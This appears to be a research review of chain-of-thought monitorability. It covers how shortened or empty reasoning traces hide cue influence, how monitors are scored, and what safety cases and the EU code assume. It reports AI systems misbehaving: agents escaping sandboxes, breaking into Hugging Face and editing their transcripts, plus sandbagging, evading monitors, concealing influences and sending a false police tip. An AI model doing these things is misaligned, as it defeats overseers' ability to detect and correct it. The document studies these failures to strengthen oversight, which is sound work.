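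Mayne and colleagues measured scores between 11% and 37% for 18 models, and drew the same conclusions when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five of their predictors to guess wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved into the men when the two groups changed places.

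The NSG also depends on how consistent the model is. If a model answers "yes" to a question in 60% of runs and "no" in the rest, even a perfect predictor will be right only 60% of the time, however good the explanation.

### Detecting an influence on the answer

To test monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a method from Guan and colleagues (2025). They added to the prompt a cue favoring a particular answer. A monitor then read only the trace and judged whether the cue had influenced the model.

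Scoring the monitor is harder than it sounds, because the model might have given the cued answer anyway. Nobody can tell this from a single run, so the method compares many runs with and without the cue. The share of cued answers that the cue must have caused is at least

$$R = \frac{P(\text{cued answer} \mid \text{cue}) - P(\text{cued answer} \mid \text{no cue})}{P(\text{cued answer} \mid \text{cue})}$$

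The monitor should flag at least this share. Its score, called g-mean², combines detections with false alarms:

$$g\text{-mean}^2 = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{R}\right) \times \sqrt{N_0 \, N_1}$$

D is the share of cued answers that the monitor flags when the cue is present. N₀ is the share of runs without the cue that the monitor correctly does not flag, and N₁ is the same share for runs where the cue was present but the model gave another answer.

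Suppose a cue raises the share of cued answers from 20% to 60%. At least two thirds of the cued answers are then due to the cue. A monitor that flags half of the cued answers gets 0.5 ÷ 0.67, or 0.75, for detection. If it raises no false alarms without the cue but flags 19% of the runs in which the model resisted the cue, the square root of 1 × 0.81 is 0.9, and the score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

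### Length pressure and prediction

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. To shorten the reasoning, they applied three methods separately to each model. They used the hard token limit from ThinkPrune, the target length in the prompt from L1, and the reward from Kimi k1.5 that compares a response's length with the lengths of other responses to the same problem. They ran each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, for a total of 15 settings.

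None of the seven test tasks involved mathematics. In six, the model read a description of a person and predicted an outcome, such as whether a patient had diabetes or an employee would soon leave. In the seventh, it chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The table gives the NSG for each setting.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
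| Hard limit | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| Relative to other responses | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| Target of 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| Target of 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| Target of 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but not always where the traces were shortest. The reward set relative to other responses shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, to around 350 tokens, and its score rose. Olmo3-7B with a target of 3,000 tokens wrote nearly three times as much, and its score fell by 18 points. With Qwen3-8B, the tightest target lowered the score less than the loosest one did.

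Most of the loss came from models answering less consistently. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked each question ten times and recorded how often the model gave its most common answer. Changes in this share correlated strongly with changes in NSG (0.87), while changes in trace length correlated only weakly (0.46). Some of the stronger correlation is automatic, because inconsistency limits how high the NSG can go. So they also estimated how much of each loss came from this lowered limit, and it was more than half in 8 of the 11 settings. The clearest exceptions were the two tighter targets on Qwen3-4B, where the lowered limit explained only about a quarter of the loss and the traces themselves probably became less informative.

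The diabetes task shows that a model can become less predictable while its traces stay much the same. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and "no" for 99% of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. With a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" in 91% of runs for patients with diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic patients, and a quarter for those with normal levels. The traces still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but the answers no longer reliably depended on it. The NSG fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

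The training itself may have damaged some of the models, apart from any effect of shorter traces. On MATH-500, Olmo3-7B wrote about 1,400 tokens after L1 training with the 3,000-token target, and about the same after training with the relative reward. It solved 67% of the problems after L1 training and 90% after the relative reward, compared with 92% before any training. L1 training also reduced its NSG by twice as much as the relative reward did. Since the traces were about equally long, L1 training must have changed something besides length. On a task about predicting the results of bank marketing, though, L1 training made Qwen3-4B more consistent and raised its NSG by around 20 points.

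Traces did lose information in cases where a small change to the question changed the model's answer. An overseer needs to predict these cases to know what would make a model behave differently. Even before training, reading the trace lowered the predictors' accuracy on them by 2 to 3 points. In one example, Olmo3-7B set aside a patient's low genetic risk in its trace and concluded that glucose mattered most. All three predictors then wrongly guessed that a patient with medium genetic risk would get the same answer. Training lowered accuracy on such cases by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

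### Length pressure and misleading cues

Detection held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues first tested for sycophancy, or adjusting an answer to what the user seems to want. They asked models for views on subjects such as clean-energy tax credits and included material that revealed the user's politics. The monitor was a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces began by summarizing the user's profile and relating the answer to it. In one trace about export controls, the model noted that the user leaned left and might therefore stress the controls' drawbacks. A remark like that takes one sentence, so it fits in a trace of a few hundred tokens.

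The second test used 150 medical exam questions. The researchers added a sentence claiming either that most colleagues believed a wrong option or that doctors diagnosed it most often. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three with the 512-token target lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

Across all settings, these losses correlated with how much shorter the traces were than the original model's (0.68). Absolute length doesn't explain them. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after training with the hard limit, yet it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. This conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on comparing only three models. Results from a single model can't separate absolute from relative length, because the two shrink together.

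The cue's influence became hidden in two ways. Sometimes the trace left out the cue. In one question, a teenager on two psychiatric drugs developed rigid muscles and a high temperature after surgery, and the correct treatment was dantrolene. The cue claimed that doctors most often chose cyproheptadine. Qwen3-8B gave this wrong answer before training and cited the cue as its reason. After training with the 512-token target, it gave the same answer but argued for the drug on clinical grounds. Among cued answers, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the cue in 6% of cases before training and 40% with this target.

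In other cases, the cue stayed in the trace but only as confirmation. In one trace, Qwen3-4B wrote that "colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma" and presented this as agreement with its own conclusion. Such cases rose from 11% to 37% of cued answers with the 512-token target. They count as failures because the monitor was told to count a cue as detected only if it appears to have shaped the answer. A monitor told to flag every mention of a colleague's opinion would catch many of them but raise more false alarms, and no monitor that reads only the trace can catch a cue that the model never mentions.

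With shorter traces, the model was easier to mislead as well as harder to monitor. The claim about colleagues raised the probability of the wrong answer by 21 percentage points in the original Qwen3-4B and by 31 points with the 512-token target. Sycophancy showed no such increase.

Earlier studies of length penalties found different effects on monitorability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite MacDermott and colleagues (2025), who found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect, though their models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because the word count relied on spaces. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed it on toy tasks. The results could both hold if mild pressure did little harm and heavy pressure did more, but the tasks and penalties differ too much to be sure.

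*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found no significant correlation between changes in trace length and changes in monitorability when models used eight loops per token instead of four. But trace length hardly changed on most tasks, so this was a weak test of whether length matters.

All three models in the main study have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained small add-on modules rather than the whole networks. They also tested only single answers. They had hoped to include tasks in which an AI agent pursues a hidden goal over many steps, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete those tasks reliably enough to measure. Overseers of agents therefore can't assume that detection would still work with shorter traces.

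### Long traces can leave out the same things

A long trace can still leave out what influenced the model's answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints at the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one option. When the hints changed the models' answers, Claude mentioned them in 25% of its traces and R1 in 39%. Some prompts stated that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Claude disclosed this type of hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

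Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it. Length may not be the cause of the omissions, because models also disclosed hints less often on harder questions, which tend to produce longer traces. But the result rules out the explanation that models omit hints to keep their traces short.

Anthropic then rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, a hint marks fish as the answer to a question about what increases cancer risk, and the model writes a long argument that fish is correct.

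*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests how a hint can shape a long trace without appearing in it. The study took traces in which a model had been given a hint but didn't mention it, then pasted longer and longer parts of them after a prompt without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no jump at one sentence. Models with a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so they may have been less inclined to reconsider when their reasoning was heading towards the hinted answer. A reader who checks each step for an obvious error could easily miss such a bias.

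Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests exaggerate the problem, because a trace compresses a large parallel computation into a few sentences and will always leave something out. They tested three small models and drew many traces for each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it reached about 90% for Gemma but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. When the hint came as metadata or as black squares next to the answer, extra traces hardly raised that chance.

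The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If every trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include at least one mention 89% of the time, but an overseer who read only one would usually find no mention. The result also comes from drawing more traces rather than writing longer ones.

Young (2026) argues in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that a figure such as R1's 39% isn't an objective property of the model, because it changes with the classifier used to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Comparing results from the same classifier before and after training is therefore safer than comparing percentages from different studies.

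A trace can also be useful without recording every influence. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* recommends thinking of the trace more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as a model's account of its own reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were too easy to require written reasoning, and that when a task does require it, models might find it harder to leave out an influence.

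### Disclosure depends on where the cue appears

The source of an influence can matter more than the length of the trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built FACE-Eval, the test set that Lewis-Lim and colleagues used for sycophancy. They gave 15 open models the same text about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. The text either summarized the preference or consisted of raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

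Their main measure is how often a model's answer follows the preference although its trace doesn't record a decision to do so:

$$\text{unrecorded influence} = \text{share of answers that follow the cue} \times (1 - \text{share of those with a recorded decision})$$

If half of the answers follow the cue and the traces record the decision to follow it in 60% of those cases, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the cue without the trace recording that decision. Requiring the trace to record the decision is stricter than requiring it to mention the cue, because a trace can mention a user's politics without connecting them to the answer.

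In all 15 models, traces recorded the decision more often when the preference appeared in the user's message than when it came from a tool, and more often when the text stated the preference directly. Unrecorded influence was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher for tool outputs than for user messages. This makes agents harder to oversee, because they get much of their information from tools. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points. A prompt that asked them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models, but in four of those this was mainly because unrecorded influence from user messages rose.

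Gema and colleagues also tested the effect of length within a single model by varying reasoning effort. When GPT-OSS-120B went from medium to high effort, its traces became about six times as long and unrecorded influence fell by 5 to 12 points. The answers followed the cue about as often, but the traces recorded that decision more often. The longer traces may have recorded the cue's influence more faithfully, or they may just have given the AI judge more text in which to find a suitable phrase.

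DeepSeek V4 Pro and another large model, Inkling, showed no such general decline at higher effort, though their traces became only 1.5 and 2.7 times as long, respectively. Both wrote shorter traces than GPT-OSS-120B did at high effort but had slightly less unrecorded influence. An overseer therefore can't use trace length to rank models by how much they disclose.

### From short traces to empty ones

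An empty trace scores zero on both tests by design. It gives a predictor no information, so the NSG is zero. It also gives a monitor no reason to raise an alarm, so the monitor detects nothing. Lewis-Lim and colleagues instructed the medical monitor not to presume that a cue had played a role if the model merely stated the cued answer.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses the same limit as a quantity called conditional mutual information:

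$$I(Z; O \mid X) = H(O \mid X) - H(O \mid X, Z)$$

X is the prompt, Z the trace and O the output. H measures uncertainty, so the formula gives how much the trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, there is one bit of uncertainty about its output. A trace that always reveals which answer is coming provides the full bit, whether it has 30 tokens or 3,000, while a trace that is always empty provides none. Bakker and Anwar turned mutual information into the training reward that restored monitorability in a model with compressed traces.

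A score of zero for the trace doesn't measure how much an overseer has lost, because the answer may disclose the same influence. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, look for tailored answers with and without access to the trace. Its score was the probability that it would rate a random tailored answer as more suspicious than a random untailored one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the trace, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. The trace added only 0.01 to 0.02 to the score when the cue was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool.

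On this task, then, losing the trace would have made the monitor only slightly worse. But the monitor wasn't very good even with the trace, and it could read a full written answer to a political or ethical question. A single-letter answer on a medical exam contains much less evidence. The models also wrote a trace in every run, even when the researchers withheld it from the monitor. A model that had to answer without writing a trace might have given a different answer.

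Extending the trend from short traces to empty ones is risky for a similar reason. Of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' three rewards, only the one that compared each response with others could favor an empty trace, and under it Qwen3-8B still averaged 382 tokens on general exam questions. Even with the tightest target, the average was 235. A sentence that acknowledges a cue takes perhaps 20 tokens, so detection could stay nearly constant while a trace shrinks from 2,000 tokens to 200, then disappear when the model writes nothing. The losses on the medical questions suggest that detection can also start to decline well before the trace is empty.

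It also matters when a model skips its reasoning. A length penalty shortens traces on all questions, while a model such as AdaptThink's skips them on questions it finds easy. The overseer may lose little if the trace would not have affected the answers to those questions. But a hint that gives a supposed answer can make a hard question easy, so the model might skip its reasoning in the very runs where the hint determined the result.

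When given a hint, one of Zaman and Srivastava's models, Llama-3-8B, often produced an empty trace or only repeated end-of-text markers. They excluded these runs from one of their faithfulness measures and don't report whether the hint made empty traces more common. Neither Lewis-Lim and colleagues nor Gema and colleagues tested models trained to choose when to skip the trace, so their results leave the same question open for newer models such as Astra, which reasons less in visible text, according to Constantin.

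## What do oversight arrangements assume about written reasoning, and does it hold?

Much current oversight assumes that an AI agent attempting something seriously harmful will write down enough of its plan for a reader to notice. This is still reasonable for long, difficult tasks. It was never a safe assumption for easy ones, and models can now do more tasks without writing out their reasoning.

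### Who relies on written reasoning

Developers use written reasoning to monitor agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra in September, describes automatic monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers use the model with tools. Inside the company, monitors cover the full record of each agent's work, including its chain of thought.

OpenAI believes such monitoring could have prevented a serious incident. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at the company escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The system wasn't running at the time, so this is the company's estimate.

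Developers also rely on written reasoning in safety cases, the arguments they make before a release that a model is safe enough. OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety case. A developer might concede that a model could attempt sabotage but argue that a monitor would see the plan in time, which is true only if the model writes the plan down. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes a similar assumption about AI agents that do research. It lists chains of thought among the records that make their work easier to audit than a person's.

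After an incident, investigators may have little to go on besides a model's written reasoning. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and, according to Henry, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had expected an automatic scorer to read these transcripts and had researched how to fake, edit or delete them. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful edits. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said even its own researchers could no longer access.

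### What the EU code asks developers to report

Regulators depend on written reasoning indirectly, through what developers tell them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) is the part of the EU's code of practice that covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show compliance in other ways. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's release.

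The code mentions chains of thought in several places:

| Part of the code | What signatories commit to | What it includes about chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5 | Monitoring models after release | Free access for independent evaluators to chains of thought, "if available" |
| Measure 5.1 | Suitable safety mitigations | Transparency into this reasoning, as one example of an emerging mitigation |
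| Measure 7.5 | Reporting material changes in risk | A chain of thought that has become less legible, as one example |
| Appendix 3.4 | Adequate access for evaluation teams | Chains of thought and activations, "as appropriate" |

Measure 7.5 is the most relevant to silent runs. Signatories must cover material changes in the risk landscape in the Model Report they send to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. One of the four examples of such changes is information for judging how well mitigations work, "e.g. if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans".

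Constantin is partly right that the code turns the 2025 position paper's request for reporting into a filing to the AI Office. In that paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to run standard evaluations of monitorability and publish the results, methods and limitations. But the code requires no particular test or score, and mentions legibility only as an example.

The word "legible" also fits silent runs poorly, because they leave no reasoning to read, whereas a compressed trace is only hard to read. A developer could take the example literally and leave out that its new model writes less. That would be a poor reading of the measure, which covers any information relevant to how well a monitor works, including a drop in written traces, which clearly affects it.

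Measures 7.2 and 7.6 may matter more. Under Measure 7.2, signatories justify why a model's risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Under Measure 7.6, they update the report if one of those conditions occurs. A company whose safety case depends on written reasoning should therefore list "the model can do dangerous tasks without writing" as such a condition. Signatories can delay the full report by up to 15 business days, but only if they send an interim version with the justification and the material changes.

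The public may see little of this, because signatories publish a summary only where assessing or reducing systemic risk requires it. The serious incident terms in the code's official text (2025) call for an analysis of the model's outputs and what led to them. Signatories also agree to keep documentation of the relevant information for at least five years, but these terms don't specify whether this must include chains of thought.

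### The necessity argument

The main reason to expect a warning in the trace comes from Korbak and colleagues. Their argument has four steps:

1. The most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying itself out of a company's systems, require planning and evasion, which are difficult.
2. A model can't do a sufficiently difficult task without using written text as working memory.
3. People can usually understand this text, because models learn from human language and by default use it much as people do.
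4. A monitor that reads the text can therefore notice the plan before the model carries it out.

They claimed only that this could make detection reliable if models keep reasoning in natural language and the worst behaviors do need extended reasoning. They also separated it from a weaker reason for optimism, which is that a model may write out its reasoning from habit even when it doesn't need to. A monitor can benefit from this habit, but training or the model itself could change it.

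Monitors have caught many cases of models exploiting flaws in their training tasks or following malicious instructions on a website. The models often stated in the trace what they were doing, with phrases as plain as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many of these statements were necessary for the task rather than habit.

### Which harmful acts are easy?

Step 1 holds for some harms but not others. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work. An agent with administrator rights could destroy a company's customer database with one command, while an agent without access would have to plan a break-in first. The difficulty of a harmful act therefore depends partly on the agent's permissions, and companies usually give agents more permissions to make them more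 useful.

Some easy acts give themselves away, and a monitor that sees only actions can block them. The trace matters most when the action looks ordinary:

| | The action looks harmful | The action looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to do** | Deleting a customer database | Deliberately failing a test of dangerous abilities |
| **Hard to do** | Breaking out of a well-secured sandbox | Hiding a security flaw in a large program |

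A model that hides a flaw in a large program probably has to work out where reviewers won't look, so its written reasoning may reveal the plan. But failing a test on purpose, known as sandbagging, can be as simple as choosing a wrong answer. Developers use these tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, yet they couldn't tell sandbagging from an honest mistake if they had only the answer and no written reasoning.

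OpenAI's results for Astra fit this pattern. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection, but on certain sabotage tasks it evaded the company's monitors only sometimes. Because OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text, it suggests in its safety overview that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". This is the current form of the necessity argument, and it offers little reassurance about sandbagging, because sandbagging is one of those lower reasoning tasks.

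### A moving threshold

Step 2 depends on how much a model can do without writing, which has increased quickly. If mathematics is any guide, GPT-5.6 Sol usually couldn't silently work out a plan that would take a competent person 20 minutes, but Astra can. Such a plan is as dangerous as before, but the theoretical reason for expecting to see it in the trace no longer applies. Korbak and colleagues predicted that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models learned to do more in their activations.

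Mathematics may be a poor guide, though. An agent works with unfamiliar systems and has to react to results it couldn't have predicted, so it can't plan the whole job in one pass. But it also writes a lot of text outside its trace, and it can store intermediate results in files, code comments or messages to other agents. A long task still forces a model to write something, but the monitor may not be reading that text. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a 2026 article by AISI, treats communication between agents as a separate source of evidence, alongside chains of thought, actions and activations.

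A safety case that relies on a model needing to write out its reasoning may therefore hold for one model and fail for its successor, even if nobody changes the monitor or the list of dangerous tasks.

### Does necessary reasoning have to be incriminating?

Even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning, it may not have to write the incriminating part. Suppose an agent wants to weaken a program's login system. It needs to work out how the system stores passwords, which functions check them and what the existing tests cover. A loyal engineer fixing a bug would work out the same things. Only the decision to weaken the system is incriminating, and a model can make that decision in a single pass, without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues concede that necessity guarantees only that some reasoning appears in the trace, and that the incriminating part could still stay hidden.

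Reasoning about how to evade review is harder to leave unwritten. An agent trying to get a flaw past reviewers has to predict what they will check, choose a disguise and keep its explanations consistent over many steps. Honest work doesn't require this kind of reasoning, and when the reasoning is long, the model has to write some of it down. The argument is therefore stronger for long, concealed schemes than for an ordinary-looking task with one bad decision in it.

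Oversight that relies on written reasoning also requires that the model can't disguise what it writes. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered reassurance on this in March 2026, but OpenAI's Astra model has much more control over its reasoning trace. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra often writes shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty.

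Monitors outside the company may not see the raw trace. The Stack reports that when AISI tested Astra through the customer interface, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. When no text appears, outside monitors can't tell whether the model wrote nothing or wrote reasoning that the interface failed to deliver.

### What a clean trace is worth

A simple formula shows how these weaknesses combine:

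$$P(\text{caught}) = \left[\,n + (1-n)\,w\,\right] \times r \times m$$

Here n is the share of harmful attempts that the model can't carry out without writing, and w is the share of the other attempts in which it writes anyway. The chance that the text reveals the harm is r, and the chance that the monitor then notices is m. The following figures are made up and use 90% for both r and m.

| Model | n | w | Caught | Caught where writing is necessary |
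|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can do little silently | 90% | 50% | 77% | 73% |
| Can do much silently | 50% | 50% | 61% | 41% |
| Can do much silently and rarely writes from habit | 50% | 10% | 45% | 41% |

From the first model to the second, the share of attempts caught falls by 16 points, but the share caught without relying on habit falls by 32. A developer that tracks only its monitor's success rate would therefore underestimate how much its safety case has weakened.

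The decline also affects alarms and clean traces differently. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless runs. An alarm then multiplies the odds that a run is harmful by 77 with the first model and by 45 with the last, which is strong evidence in both cases. A clean trace cuts the odds to about a quarter of what they were with the first model, but only to a little over half with the last. Monitoring can therefore still be well worth doing when a clean trace is no longer good evidence of safety. Korbak and colleagues make the same distinction for tasks that don't require written reasoning, and warn against a false sense of security.

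Experts broadly expected this kind of decline before Astra's release. For *Loss of Oversight*, a report AISI published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could weaken and concluded that its current foundations are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. In a post about the report, Taylor gave a personal view that oversight was then "pretty decent", because people could usually catch a model that deliberately did something bad. The report described the chain of thought as the most informative signal available to monitors and found that newer methods weren't mature enough to replace it.

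### Keeping reasoning readable

One response is to train and design models in ways that protect the written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider monitorability when deciding whether to adopt a new architecture, and return to an earlier version of a model if it falls during training. Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping the most informative signals out of training, so that they remain an independent check, and keeping both reasoning and memory in text.

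Staff at Redwood Research have objected most strongly to architectures that move reasoning out of text, partly because later models could take the technique further. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that Greenblatt's warning about Astra's design applied only if a press report was true.

The best reply is that a ban on loops would slow the loss without stopping it if better pretraining also makes models better at silent reasoning, as OpenAI found. To stop it, developers might have to give up some general capability, and a company that did so alone could fall behind its competitors. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's work on preparing for self-improving AI, has called for companies to agree on shared limits for this reason, according to The Stack.

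A strict rule could also prevent better safety methods. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, gives the example of process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers. This might make models safer, but it may require training on the trace, which could make the trace less trustworthy. The Forum leaves open the possibility that process supervision is still the right choice.

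### Making models write more

Developers could also require a model to reason in writing before every action, but this would use a lot of compute. Qwen3-8B wrote nearly five times as much on school mathematics problems with reasoning on, and its accuracy was about the same. On some kinds of task, written reasoning makes answers worse. Monitors would also have to read the extra text.

Requiring written reasoning only for consequential actions would use far fewer tokens. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, and 20 of them are hard to undo, such as payments or deletions. At 300 tokens of reasoning per action, a rule for every action would add 300,000 tokens, while a rule for only those 20 would add 6,000. But someone would have to decide in advance which actions are consequential, and a series of harmless-looking steps could add up to something serious.

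A more basic objection is that when a model is required to write out its reasoning, the text may have no bearing on what it does. If the model can already choose its action in one pass, it can write a respectable reason that played no part in the choice. Korbak and colleagues raise a related problem with models that reason only because a prompt tells them to. Training has pushed such a model to make all its output look helpful and harmless, including its reasoning.

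Bakker and Anwar partly address this with training that rewards a trace for carrying information about the model's own output. The training doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to get past one. It restored compressed traces and also helped models whose traces had become less informative through training against a monitor or on artificial documents. In undamaged models, it made monitors better at predicting unsafe responses and gave the trace more influence on the final answer.

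But a trace can help predict an output without explaining it. If an agent writes "I will approve this payment" and then approves it, the trace predicts the action perfectly but gives no reason for it. The training also strengthens the habit of writing out reasoning but can't make it necessary again, so a model that can act without written reasoning might still do so when it has a reason to.

Reasoning that a model is required to write still has some use even if it plays no part in what the model does, because it gives a monitor a stated reason to check against the facts. If an agent writes that a manager approved a payment and no approval exists, the overseer can learn that the agent gave a false reason, which a payment with no written reason wouldn't have revealed.

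### Disclosure and limits

Others focus on making developers report any loss of oversight. AISI warns that some loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on. Taylor and colleagues want developers to state which of these properties each safety claim relies on, measure them, and forecast whether they will last. Disclosure is much easier than changing a model, and it lets outsiders check whether an old safety case still applies.

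OpenAI disclosed the decline in Astra's monitorability but released the model anyway. According to The Stack, the company has since promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to this only if they know what the limit is and how the company measures it.

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take a firmer position in *Suspicious Minds*, an article on the legal site Lawfare. They argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinize. Their examples are incidents from 2026, including one in which agents from Anthropic ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department.

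That case illustrates why a record of reasoning matters for accountability. The false tip would look the same whether the agent believed it, misunderstood its task or meant to deceive the police, but each explanation calls for a different remedy and may put responsibility on different people. A trace could help investigators tell which explanation is right, when they might otherwise have to guess.

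One reply is that accountability doesn't always require knowing what an agent intended. The law often holds manufacturers responsible for defective products regardless of intent, and it could treat developers the same way. This would give developers a reason to prevent harm and compensate victims without anyone having to read a trace. But liability applies only after harm has occurred, and it doesn't identify what a developer should fix. The principle that capability gains must never reduce scrutability is also hard to apply literally, since it could rule out almost any large improvement in pretraining.

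### Watching actions and activations

According to draganover, both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. If written reasoning becomes less reliable, the obvious alternative is to monitor actions, because an agent can't do harm in the world without acting. Developers can combine monitoring with control protocols, which block suspicious actions, undo them, or have the model try again. Researchers at Redwood helped develop this approach, which doesn't assume that the model is honest or writes anything down.

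The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether action monitoring and control would be enough to prevent harm. Taylor and colleagues regard action-only monitoring as a minimum safeguard that works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. AISI's later tests in simulated sandboxes support this view, since the monitor caught nearly every escape that took the most complex actions but missed many simple ones. Sandbagging would also get past action-only monitoring.

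Activations could in principle reveal what neither text nor actions show. Henry argues that the main model in the Hugging Face incident seemed unreadable partly because nobody tried to read it. He found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's or OpenAI's report. A model that behaves well only when there are signs of observation can pass a behavioral test, but behaving this way doesn't obviously help it hide its internal computation.

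Henry accepts that the tools are the weak point, citing Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models doing long tasks in complex environments. Some simpler tools are further along. According to Taylor, developers have begun to use linear probes in some products. A probe can flag a pattern that researchers have trained it to find, but it doesn't give them a readable account of a plan they hadn't thought of.

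Combining methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. Two monitors that each miss 20% of harmful runs will both miss only 4% if their failures are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if it misses the same runs as the first. Taylor therefore recommends studying which methods are likely to fail together.

Investigators also need enough records to reproduce an incident, as Taylor and colleagues recommend. If a developer saves the exact version of the model and all of its input, investigators can run it again later and record its activations, even if the original trace was empty. This would have helped after the Hugging Face break-in. It doesn't require any advance in interpretability, though better tools would make the saved model more useful.

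### Relying on alignment

OpenAI calls alignment, which means training a model so that it isn't inclined to misbehave, the "primary lever" against misaligned behavior, and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection. Its safety overview reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitoring flagged Astra for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior about half as often as Sol. A monitor's misses matter less if the model rarely attempts harm. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a seesaw in which models may be becoming safer while they become harder to monitor.

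Either trend can reduce the number of flags. Suppose Sol and Astra each misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. Missed cases probably don't fully explain Astra's lower flag count, because the tasks didn't push Astra to hide anything and OpenAI's other alignment tests also showed improvement. But models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes those results less certain too.

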